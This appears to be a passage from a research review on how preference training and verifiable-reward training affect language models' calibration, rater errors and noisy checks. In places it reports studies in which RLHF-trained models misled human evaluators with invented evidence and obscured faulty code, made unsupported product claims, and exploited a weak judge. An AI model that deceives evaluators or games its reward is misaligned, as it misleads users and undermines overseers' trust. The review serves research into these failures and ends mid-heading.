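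Human mistakes are easiest to measure on questions with known answers. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people to judge answers about long passages and 10 students to judge computer programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Before the models had any RLHF, the evaluators were wrong about 31% of the programs and 41–43% of the answers, where guessing would give 50%. These rates may not apply to ordinary preference data, because the tasks were hard and the evaluators judged one answer at a time instead of choosing between two.

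Those evaluators also seem to have made many of the same mistakes. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with whether the programs were correct. If correctness were the only thing linking two evaluators' verdicts, the correlation between them would be about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, though this calculation is rough because there were only ten evaluators. The shared mistakes probably came from limited testing. In a pilot study, the evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so most of them would accept a program that failed only on difficult inputs. Adding more evaluators who worked this way would not remove the error.

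Without an answer key, people can't tell from disagreement alone who is mistaken. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, asked people whether chatbot replies contained faults such as empty rhetoric or misleading half-truths. Agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The disagreement could come partly from inattention and partly from different ideas of what counts as misleading.

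Estimates for real preference datasets usually mix mistakes with honest disagreement. Wang and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2024) for the estimate that 20–40% of pairs are noisy. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study but describes the pairs as "corrupted or inconsistent", which could include honest disagreement. A 40% rate would be much less worrying if it reflected disagreement rather than mistakes.

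*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) uses separate formulas for mislabelling and uncertainty. Mislabelling flips each choice with a fixed probability, while uncertainty divides the true reward gap by a constant before the rater chooses. A single pair is not enough to tell them apart. A 90% preference, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.20, falls to 75% if uncertainty halves the gap and to 74% if 20% of choices are flipped. The difference is larger on more obvious pairs, where a 99% preference falls to 91% with the same uncertainty but to 79% with the same flip rate. Frequent errors on pairs with an obvious answer are therefore a sign of mislabelling rather than uncertainty.

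### Reward models that score confidence more highly

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether a bias towards confidence reaches the reward model. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better ("chosen") answer and a worse ("rejected") one. To each answer they attached a random confidence score, either a high one from 7 to 10 or a low one from 0 to 3, along with an instruction explaining the scale. They then compared the rewards in four conditions:

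- the original answers, with no confidence scores
- the chosen answer with low confidence against the rejected answer with high confidence
- two copies of the chosen answer, one with high confidence and one with low
- two copies of the rejected answer, one with high confidence and one with low

The main tests covered a reward model built for reinforcement learning and a DPO model, which implies a reward for each answer. Both separated chosen from rejected answers well in the original pairs, but they preferred the rejected answer much more often when it had the high confidence score. Given two copies of the same answer, they consistently rewarded the more confident copy more, whether the answer was good or bad.

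The result for rejected answers is the clearest evidence of bias, because high confidence in a good answer may deserve a higher reward. The experiments establish that reward models favour confidence, but not that rater errors are the cause. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no explicit confidence scores, so raters did not teach the bias by choosing "Confidence: 9" over "Confidence: 2". Perhaps the reward models generalized from confident prose that raters had liked. Wen and colleagues cite work by Hosking and others in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive. The bias could also come from pretraining data, where high scores often appear beside praise.

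### What happened to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues first compared two publicly available preference-trained models with the versions from before that training. They asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The preference-trained versions gave mostly high ratings, while the earlier versions gave a wider range.

They then trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on 20,480 prompts. In one run, none of the prompts asked for a confidence score. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model's bias could directly affect the score. The table gives Llama's results on two of the six test datasets when it answered without reasoning first. PPO-M and PPO-C are the study's two proposed remedies.

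| Training | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 41.1% | 0.461 | 0.551 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 46.5% | 0.425 | 0.544 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 44.1% | 0.548 | 0.525 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 | 47.0% | 0.399 | 0.581 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 | 44.6% | 0.349 | 0.486 |

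The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary PPO harms calibration, as Leng and colleagues say it does. Llama's ECE fell in 9 of the 12 combinations of dataset and answering style. When Mistral answered directly, its ECE rose on five of the six datasets, but by less than 0.02 each time.

Llama's ECE fell because the model got more answers right, not because it became less confident. On school mathematics problems where it could reason first, its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% while its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, so Llama's average confidence must have risen slightly, from about 98.5% to 99.6%.

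The harm is much clearer in the run with confidence prompts, where ECE rose above its starting level in 9 of the 12 combinations. On the same mathematics problems without reasoning, accuracy was 10.5%, ECE was 0.895 and AUROC was 0.5. At that accuracy, the constant model from the discussion of calibration would have the same ECE and AUROC if it gave itself 10 out of 10 on every question. Part of the problem existed before RLHF, when Llama's AUROC on these problems was only 0.518 and its confidence averaged about 98%.

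### Two remedies

PPO-M retrains the reward model so that high confidence earns more on chosen answers and less on rejected ones. Each answer appears with both a high and a low confidence score, and the additional training minimizes:

loss = −log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

R is the reward and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. PPO-M used the same prompts as the ordinary run with confidence prompts, so comparing the two shows the effect of changing the reward model. For direct answers, PPO-M lowered Llama's ECE on all six datasets. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias caused at least part of the overconfidence.

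PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts each reward during training. It removes the confidence score from the answer, finds the reward r̂ for what remains, and compares it with a running average of recent rewards, r̄:

adjusted reward = r̂ + w × (r̂ − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and w is set to 2. If an answer's reward is 1 point above the average, a confidence of 90% adds 0.8 points and a confidence of 10% subtracts 0.8. For an answer 1 point below the average, the signs reverse. PPO-C also lowered Llama's ECE on all six datasets, often by more than PPO-M did. Scores on two tests of general chat ability stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

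Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C improved discrimination much. Llama's confidence was lower on average, but it still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.61 for direct answers across the six datasets. The design of the rewards may partly explain this. Under PPO-C, the expected reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so if an answer is likely to earn an above-average reward, stating 100% maximizes the expected reward even when the answer is far from certain to be correct. Both methods also use human preference in place of correctness, so if raters preferred a false answer, PPO-M trains the reward model to favour high confidence in it.

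A version for DPO worked better. Leng and colleagues continued training a DPO-trained Mistral model on preference pairs, with or without terms like those in PPO-M. On mathematics problems with reasoning, the confidence terms reduced ECE from 0.346 to 0.189 and raised AUROC from 0.595 to 0.718, with similar accuracy. On science questions with reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.669 to 0.762, although ECE got slightly worse. The model evidently had, or could easily learn, information about its mistakes that its earlier confidence scores did not reflect.

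In their later comparison of training methods, Xie and colleagues found that preference training also harmed the calibration of output probabilities.

### An earlier repair with a single number

Concern about RLHF and calibration began with output probabilities. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, and found its probabilities for answer options badly calibrated. Leng and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report as further evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident, possibly by sharpening their output probabilities.

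Kadavath and colleagues repaired most of the damage to calibration on three evaluations with a single temperature setting, T = 2.5. Temperature divides the scores behind the probabilities by T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two options, this setting turns a confidence of 95% into 76% and one of 99% into 86%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

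The repair suggests that RLHF had distorted the model's confidence without destroying the knowledge behind it. The temperature of 2.5 contains no information about which answers are wrong, and with two options it doesn't change the order of the model's confidence scores. If answers given with 76% confidence after the repair are right about 76% of the time, the original probabilities must already have distinguished safer answers from riskier ones. A model that had lost this information would resemble the constant model, and changing the temperature could not restore it.

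The formula for the ideal trained model suggests why such a simple repair could work. Suppose raters tend to prefer answers to which the model already gave higher probability, so that the reward gap between two answers is c times the logarithm of their original odds. The new odds are then the original odds raised to the power 1 + c/β. This is the same as lowering the temperature, and setting T to 1 + c/β reverses it exactly. A temperature of 2.5 would correspond to c/β = 1.5. Kadavath and colleagues mention a similar result from an earlier study, in which models trained with RLHF had gender-bias scores very close to those of an ordinary language model at a lower temperature.

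Adjusting the temperature cannot remove the effect of a bonus for confident wording, because the bonus changes the odds by an amount unrelated to the model's original probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues also caution that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature could not fix. Their quick test covered only probabilities for listed options. When a model writes "10 out of 10" after every answer, as Llama nearly did, rescaling the written number cannot recover differences in confidence between answers, although the underlying probabilities might still vary.

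### Misled people and uncommitted models

Wen and colleagues' main experiment tested whether RLHF teaches models to convince people of wrong answers. For questions about long passages, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and one on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgments, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This rule imitated the evaluators' habits and is another systematic error, because a program that fails only on harder inputs still gets the reward.

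| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues found that after RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but the models were barely more accurate. The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read, some of which passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the main cause was the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning in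 general.

The error rates also suggest how the problem could compound. If developers collected new labels from the same evaluators, those labels would be worse than the first set. The evaluators' 58.5% error rate is worse than guessing, and a flip rate above one half reverses the learned order instead of only shrinking the gaps.

However, this experiment measured what human evaluators came to believe and how confident they were, not whether the model could recognize its errors. The only test of the model's internals used a probe that had detected faulty programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them under certain conditions. On the RLHF models, the probe did little better than chance, which shows only that the method did not transfer. The probe was trained on yes-or-no answers about whether the AI was helpful, so it may detect something like deliberate deception,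 which the RLHF models need not have represented at all.

Liang and colleagues came closer to measuring what the model itself represents. In their main test, Llama models acted as a shopping assistant. The researchers gave the assistant private information that a product had the feature the customer wanted, that it lacked the feature, or that left the matter open. The RLHF versions, which came from the researchers' earlier work, had been trained for immediate user satisfaction. After this training, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature in 67.9% of cases where it did not, up from 11.8%, and in 84.5% of cases where the information was missing, up from 20.9%.

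To compare these claims with what the model represented, the researchers also asked about the feature in a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability p that it was present. Their "Bullshit Index" measures how little the claims y (1 for yes, 0 for no) depend on that probability:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

The index is near 0 when a model's claims closely follow its probabilities and near 1 when they are unrelated to them. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Positive claims increased most where the model gave the feature a low probability, so it had apparently not come to represent those features as present. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

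This resembles the behavior of the models that gave wrong answers in free text but still chose the right option from a list. The evidence is indirect, because the index measures how closely a model's claims track its probabilities, not whether those probabilities stayed accurate, and it would rise even if both had changed. The test also covers only facts that were in the prompt or missing from it, so it doesn't show whether RLHF affects a model's ability to spot mistakes in its own knowledge or reasoning. The study didn't include a model trained on accurate ratings for comparison.

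In the shopping test, unsupported claims became 55.6 percentage points more common, and vague qualifiers such as "may help in some cases" became 26.8 points more common. Measuring only how assertive a model sounds would miss part of this change.

### Losses that allow for flipped preferences

If developers know the rate of random flips, they can correct for it during training. Wang and colleagues write Δ for the reward gap in favour of the recorded choice, set a = η/(1 − η), and replace the ordinary loss with:

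loss = −log((exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1))

With no flips, a is zero and the corrected loss is the same as the ordinary loss. With 20% flips, a is 0.25, and an observed preference of 0.74 gives a gap of 2.20 instead of 1.05. Apart from a constant, the corrected loss is the forward correction for classifiers, applied to two classes. It likewise reduces the effect of labels that contradict what the model has learned. If the model favours the other answer by a gap of 3, the recorded choice pushes against that gap with strength 0.95 under the ordinary loss but only 0.12 under the corrected one.

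Even with the corrected loss, training long enough on a single label for each pair could lead the model to memorize mistakes. Wang and colleagues avoided this in a small synthetic test by sampling many labels for one pair whose right answer was certain. With the ordinary loss, the model's preference for the right answer settled at about 0.8 when 20% of the labels were flipped and 0.6 when 40% were. With the corrected loss, the flips did not lower the preference in this way.

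Because developers rarely know the flip rate, Wang and colleagues recommend setting it high. Their proof that an overestimate does no harm assumes that every pair has one answer that all careful raters would prefer. This assumption fails when raters honestly disagree. Suppose raters make no mistakes and split 74–26. A loss that assumes 20% of labels are flipped corrects for mistakes the raters didn't make, so the model learns a preference of 0.90. If the split is 80–20 or wider, the loss is lowest when the model is completely certain of the majority's choice. A correction that helps with mistakes can therefore make a model overconfident about matters of taste.

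The published results mostly measure which answers win. On a summarization task with 40% of labels flipped, and with GPT-5 as judge, answers picked by Wang and colleagues' corrected reward model beat the starting model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for those picked by the ordinary reward model. Qu and colleagues also report better summaries and dialogue at different flip rates. The main result in *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) is an average win rate of 60.5% against ordinary DPO. Im and Li measure preference accuracy, which counts a pair as correct whenever the gap has the right sign, regardless of its size. None of these figures shows whether a model preference of 0.90 corresponds to 90% agreement among people, or whether the model's confidence in its answers is any better calibrated.

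Cho and colleagues' method separates mistakes from close calls by treating each label as a mixture of correct, reversed and tied. For a probable tie, the loss pulls the model's preference gap between the two responses towards zero, which should avoid the false certainty that comes from treating honest disagreement as error. The method estimates which state is likely from the gap the model has already learned. A large gap in favour of the recorded choice suggests a correct label, and a large gap against it suggests a reversed one.

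RE-PO applies similar reasoning to individual raters. If the model gives a recorded choice a probability p, and the rater's estimated reliability is k, the label is correct with probability:

weight = pk / (pk + (1 − p)(1 − k))

If a rater has a reliability of 0.7, their label receives a weight of 0.95 when the model gives their choice a 90% probability, and 0.21 when it gives 10%. The rater's reliability is then updated to the average weight of their labels. This works well against careless raters, whose mistakes contradict a pattern that most other labels support. But if most raters prefer confident wording, the model learns that preference too. The method then rates them as reliable and gives less weight to the few who preferred the hedged, correct answer.

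## Right-or-wrong rewards, with accurate and inaccurate checks

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer and returns 1 or 0. The program ignores tone, so unlike a reward model, it can't reward confident wording. In most experiments, even training with an accurate check damages a model's ability to recognize its own mistakes. The effect of an inaccurate check is therefore the damage it adds beyond what an accurate one causes.

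### Why a confident guess costs nothing

Suppose a model's best guess at a question has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing earns an average reward of 0.3, while "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with any chance of being right therefore earns more on average than "I don't know". The reward is also the same whether the model calls its answer certain or unlikely, so training doesn't reward it for distinguishing the two.

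Kalai and colleagues make a related argument about tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure, and developers who want high scores will favour the model that guesses. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the threshold is 75%, the penalty is 3 points, and an answer with probability p of being right scores p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, on average. This is better than the zero for abstaining only when p is above 75%. Kang and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 fit this reasoning, since the model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining scored as badly as a wrong answer and abstained when abstaining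 scored better than a wrong answer.

Right-or-wrong rewards also push output probabilities towards certainty. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and the answer is A for 60% of them and B for the other 40%. Fine-tuning on example answers has its lowest loss when the model gives A a probability of 0.6, which matches how often A is right. In reinforcement learning, a model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, while a model that always answers A gets 0.60. The best policy therefore gives A a probability of 1, even though every label is correct and A is wrong 40% of the time.

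Xie and colleagues give a version of this argument, as do Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Ma and colleagues' proof goes a little too far in concluding that the best policy must settle on one particular response, since spreading probability over several correct responses would get the same reward. This doesn't affect the point about final answers.

### Training with accurate checks

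In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. During ordinary training, the model gave only its reasoning and an answer. The researchers asked for its confidence afterwards, so any change in stated confidence was a side effect of that training.

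The table compares this model with the untrained one and with a model trained on the Brier reward, which includes confidence. For the ordinary model, it also shows confidence taken from the probability of the answer's tokens and from a second network trained to predict whether the answer was right.

| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other tasks: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
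|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, second network | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Brier reward, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

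On HotpotQA, ordinary training lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model got more answers right. Its Brier score and error rate were also 0.37. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have exactly these figures and an AUROC of 0.5. On the other tasks, ECE, Brier score and error rate were all 0.46, so the trained model must have stated near-certainty almost every time on both sets of tasks. Accuracy hardly changed on the other tasks, so the extra confidence raised ECE there from 0.40 to 0.46.

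Discrimination fell to chance, but it started at only 0.54. The untrained model's stated confidence already averaged about 93% and barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so there was little ability to lose. The trained model's answer probabilities were much more informative than its stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues' comparison does not include this figure for the untrained model, so it does not show whether training raised or lowered it.

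*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the comparison with three models trained on mathematics problems. It tested the models' stated confidence on mathematics and on six sets of general reasoning and factual questions. The table shows values before and after ordinary RLVR.

| Model | Mathematics: AUROC | ECE | Other tasks: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 → 0.45 | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.49 → 0.50 |
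| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.65 → 0.55 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 0.61 → 0.51 | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.61 → 0.52 | 0.44 → 0.53 |

In all three models, ECE fell on mathematics and rose on other tasks, although the rise for Qwen2.5-7B was tiny. Discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, also got worse outside mathematics in all three. Qwen3-8B's discrimination improved on mathematics, so it does not always fall to chance. Lower accuracy explains some of the rise in ECE on other tasks. Llama's accuracy on those tasks fell by 5.5 points, which is more than half the rise in its ECE. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 4 points while its ECE rose by 14, so most of the rise came from higher confidence.

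Ma and colleagues measured output probabilities as well as stated confidence. As they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the average probability it assigned to its responses on a 2024 contest rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248, and AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749.

Rising accuracy can lower ECE by itself, so Ma and colleagues also report a "positive calibration error" that counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. These figures are higher than ECE, which the published formula does not allow, so they are presumably averages over the overconfident answers alone. If so, those answers became more overconfident. For stated confidence, positive calibration error fell from 0.426 to 0.363, and AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532. Whether RLVR harmed calibration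 in this study depends on the measure, but discrimination fell for both kinds of confidence.

### Three training methods on identical data

In Xie and colleagues' comparison of training methods, fine-tuning on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning all lowered Qwen3-4B's ECE from its starting value of 0.163. Fine-tuning lowered it much further than the other two, which look harmful to calibration only when compared with fine-tuning.

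The ranking is similar for discrimination, measured by AUROC, which was 0.806 at the start, 0.879 after fine-tuning, 0.809 after reinforcement learning and 0.785 after preference training. The abstract describes the last two methods as degrading the reliability of confidence, which fits the small drop after preference training but not the slight rise after reinforcement learning. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show the effect of a first round.

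Fine-tuning had an advantage here because its training data included questions asking whether the model's own answer was correct, and cross-entropy loss trains the probability of "Yes" to match how often "Yes" is correct.

Xie and colleagues also show why the distribution of confidence scores matters. They let the model look up a document whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Before fine-tuning, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25.0% to 30.6%, because fewer than 6% of its answers had a confidence between those values. After fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%, so a developer could choose almost any balance between fewer lookups and higher accuracy.

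### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to have the model state a confidence q after its answer and to subtract the Brier score from the reward:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With 90% confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the confidence q equals p, where it is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² grows with p, the model also maximizes its average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

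The reward needs the correctness term. With the Brier score alone, the average reward at the best confidence would be −p(1 − p), so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.25. Some other scoring rules fail even with the correctness term. Under a logarithmic score, the honest 50% answer earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that adding the correctness term works for scoring rules whose penalties are suitably bounded, as the Brier score's are.

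On HotpotQA, the Brier reward lowered ECE to 0.03, with an accuracy of 62.1% compared with 63.0% for the ordinary reward. Most of the improvement in ECE came from the reward rather than the prompt, which asked the model to reason about its uncertainty. Giving the same prompt to the ordinary model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained on the Brier reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without that reasoning. On new tasks its ECE was higher, at 0.21, and the model could still give high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

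The loss of accuracy varies between studies. Lee and Lee found that the Brier reward lowered mathematics accuracy by 0.6 points in Qwen3-8B but by 7.4 points in the Llama model. In Ma and colleagues' tests, accuracy with the Brier reward averaged 56.5%. The ordinary model reached 60.4%, or 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, so some of the apparent loss may come from asking for confidence.

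Damani and colleagues' theorem describes the best possible model but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it without some loss in accuracy or calibration. Ma and colleagues argue that these two goals conflict during training. If a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right, the update that raises its accuracy also raises its confidence, but better calibration requires lowering it. They therefore apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. This gave an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with an ECE of 0.139 for the Brier reward.

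### How much error can the check contain?

Everything so far assumes that the check is right. Three studies disagree about what happens when it is wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found no safe error rate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found little loss in most settings with up to 30% of the labels wrong. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) argues that imperfect checks can support effective training.

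| Study | Models and tasks | Source of the errors | Effect on accuracy or test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B; mathematics | Wrong answers that the model had written, fixed in the answer key | 1.5% lower with 10% wrong labels, 9.8% lower with 100% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen and Llama models, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters; mathematics, science and graph puzzles | The model's own most common wrong answer, fixed in the answer key | Close to clean training up to 30% in most settings |
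| Plesner and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3-8B; short Python programs | All verdicts on a problem reversed by chance, redrawn at each encounter | Within 1 point up to 20%, 2 points lower at 30% |

Zhu and Kang re-examined a result from Shao and colleagues, in which training on only wrong answers seemed to come within 5% of training on right ones. They looked at 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had rejected an equivalent form of the right answer. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and used an equivalence-checking program and a GPT-5 judge to find supposedly wrong answers that matched one. After checking samples of the judge's verdicts by hand, they removed the matches, which made up 16.4% of the set. Training on the rest gave accuracy 8.5–10% lower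 than training on clean labels.

That result was no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required box. Much of Qwen's gain from RLVR on mathematics therefore seems not to depend on correct labels. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels, and some of those gains may not have depended on correct labels either. Their Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Llama's reward during mathematics training was almost the same at every error rate, so the model was apparently fitting wrong answers as easily as right ones, which is the same memorization seen in classifiers.

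These two studies used similar wrong labels, and their results at low error rates differ less than their conclusions do. A loss of 1.5% is about the size of chance variation on tests of a few hundred questions, though Zhu and Kang's losses grew steadily with the error rate. The choice between calling this "no safe threshold" and "close to clean training" depends partly on how small a loss one thinks matters.

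Plesner and colleagues studied a kind of error that is easier for a model to overcome. Their checker decided anew whether to reverse its verdicts on a problem each time that problem came up in training. At a 20% error rate, the check pushes the model the right way 80% of the time and the wrong way 20% of the time, which leaves a net push of 60% in the right direction. By contrast, a wrong entry in an answer key pushes the model in the same wrong direction every time. Feng and colleagues found a similar difference in an experiment with images, where several independent labels for each photograph prevented much of the harm that a single wrong label did.

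Plesner and colleagues are more cautious in the text of their paper than in its title. With 20% errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and they do not claim a general threshold. The pattern of errors also mattered. With 10% of verdicts wrong, the best score was 0.891 when the verdicts on all attempts at a problem were reversed together and 0.864 when verdicts were reversed individually, compared with a clean score of 0.900. The training method learns from which attempts look best, and reversing individual verdicts can change that.

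Plesner and colleagues also replaced the program tests with language models that judged whether the code would pass, and these judges make systematic errors. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's ratings kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct code, but the code the smaller one accepted was more often wrong. This fits the danger Egashira and colleagues describe, in which a model learns to produce whatever a checker wrongly accepts. However, each judge was used in only one run, and Plesner and colleagues did not establish what the model had exploited.

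Zhu and Kang tested the effect of real errors using BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 examples (62%), and five models were 5.7–12.1% less accurate when trained on the uncorrected versions than on the corrected ones. Ordinary human errors can therefore do serious harm, but the error rate here was twice the 30% rate, so the result doesn't show whether a smaller share would be tolerable. A forward correction like the one used for classifiers did not reliably help.

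### Wrong labels that never act

In ordinary fine-tuning, every wrong label changes the model, because training raises the probability of the labeled answer. In RLVR, the model has to produce the wrong answer before the check can reward it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) calls a wrong label active if the model can produce that answer and inactive if it can't.

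The usual training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the right answer is 12, and the model answers 12 five times and 15 three times. If the answer key wrongly lists 15, the average reward is 0.375. Each 15 gets an advantage of +1.29 and each 12 gets −0.77, so the model learns the mistake. If the key instead lists 7,000, all eight rewards and advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

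The division can change because it depends on what the model happens to sample. A wrong answer with a probability of 5% will appear in about a third of groups of eight samples. A single reward can then make it more likely to appear again.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems with each kind of wrong label. For inactive labels, they used text the model was unlikely to write. For active labels, they repeatedly updated the label to a wrong answer the model had just given. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and three broader ones. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8% on the mathematics tests and 27.7% on the broader ones.

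| Wrong labels | Mathematics: inactive | Mathematics: active | Broader tests: inactive | Broader tests: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

With 90% inactive labels, the model could learn from only 80 problems but still gained 11 points on mathematics. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that some Qwen models could learn from as few as eight problems. With 90% active labels, the model ended up worse than before training.

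One result from Zhu and Kang fits less well. When they replaced every answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell well below that of the untrained model, even though few of these numbers should match anything the model writes. Perhaps the accidental matches caused the drop, because with no correct labels left, they were all that training could reward.

Yang and colleagues also observed that accuracy on correctly and wrongly labelled problems rose together early in training, before accuracy on the wrongly labelled ones fell behind. This resembles early learning in classifiers.

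### The missing measurement

None of these four studies of inaccurate checks reports ECE, AUROC or any other comparison of confidence with correctness among its main results. They measured whether models solved problems, so their disagreement over tolerable error rates is about accuracy. A model trained with 30% wrong labels could keep its accuracy and still become worse at recognizing its mistakes, as models trained with accurate checks often do.

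The closest evidence is Zhu and Kang's measurement of entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Training a model on its own wrong answers left its entropy 9% lower on average than training it on correct ones. It also earned more than twice as much reward with the wrong answers, because it already tended to give them. Zhu and Kang describe the result as overconfidence. A model whose probabilities become more concentrated as its accuracy falls is probably more overconfident, but next-token entropy doesn't measure confidence in a final answer.

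In Yang and colleagues' experiments with 50% active wrong labels, adding a penalty for overly concentrated probabilities raised accuracy on the broader tests from 49.1% to 56.2%. Excess certainty may therefore be part of how wrong labels cause harm, though this experiment also measured only accuracy.

### What a Brier reward would teach under a flawed check

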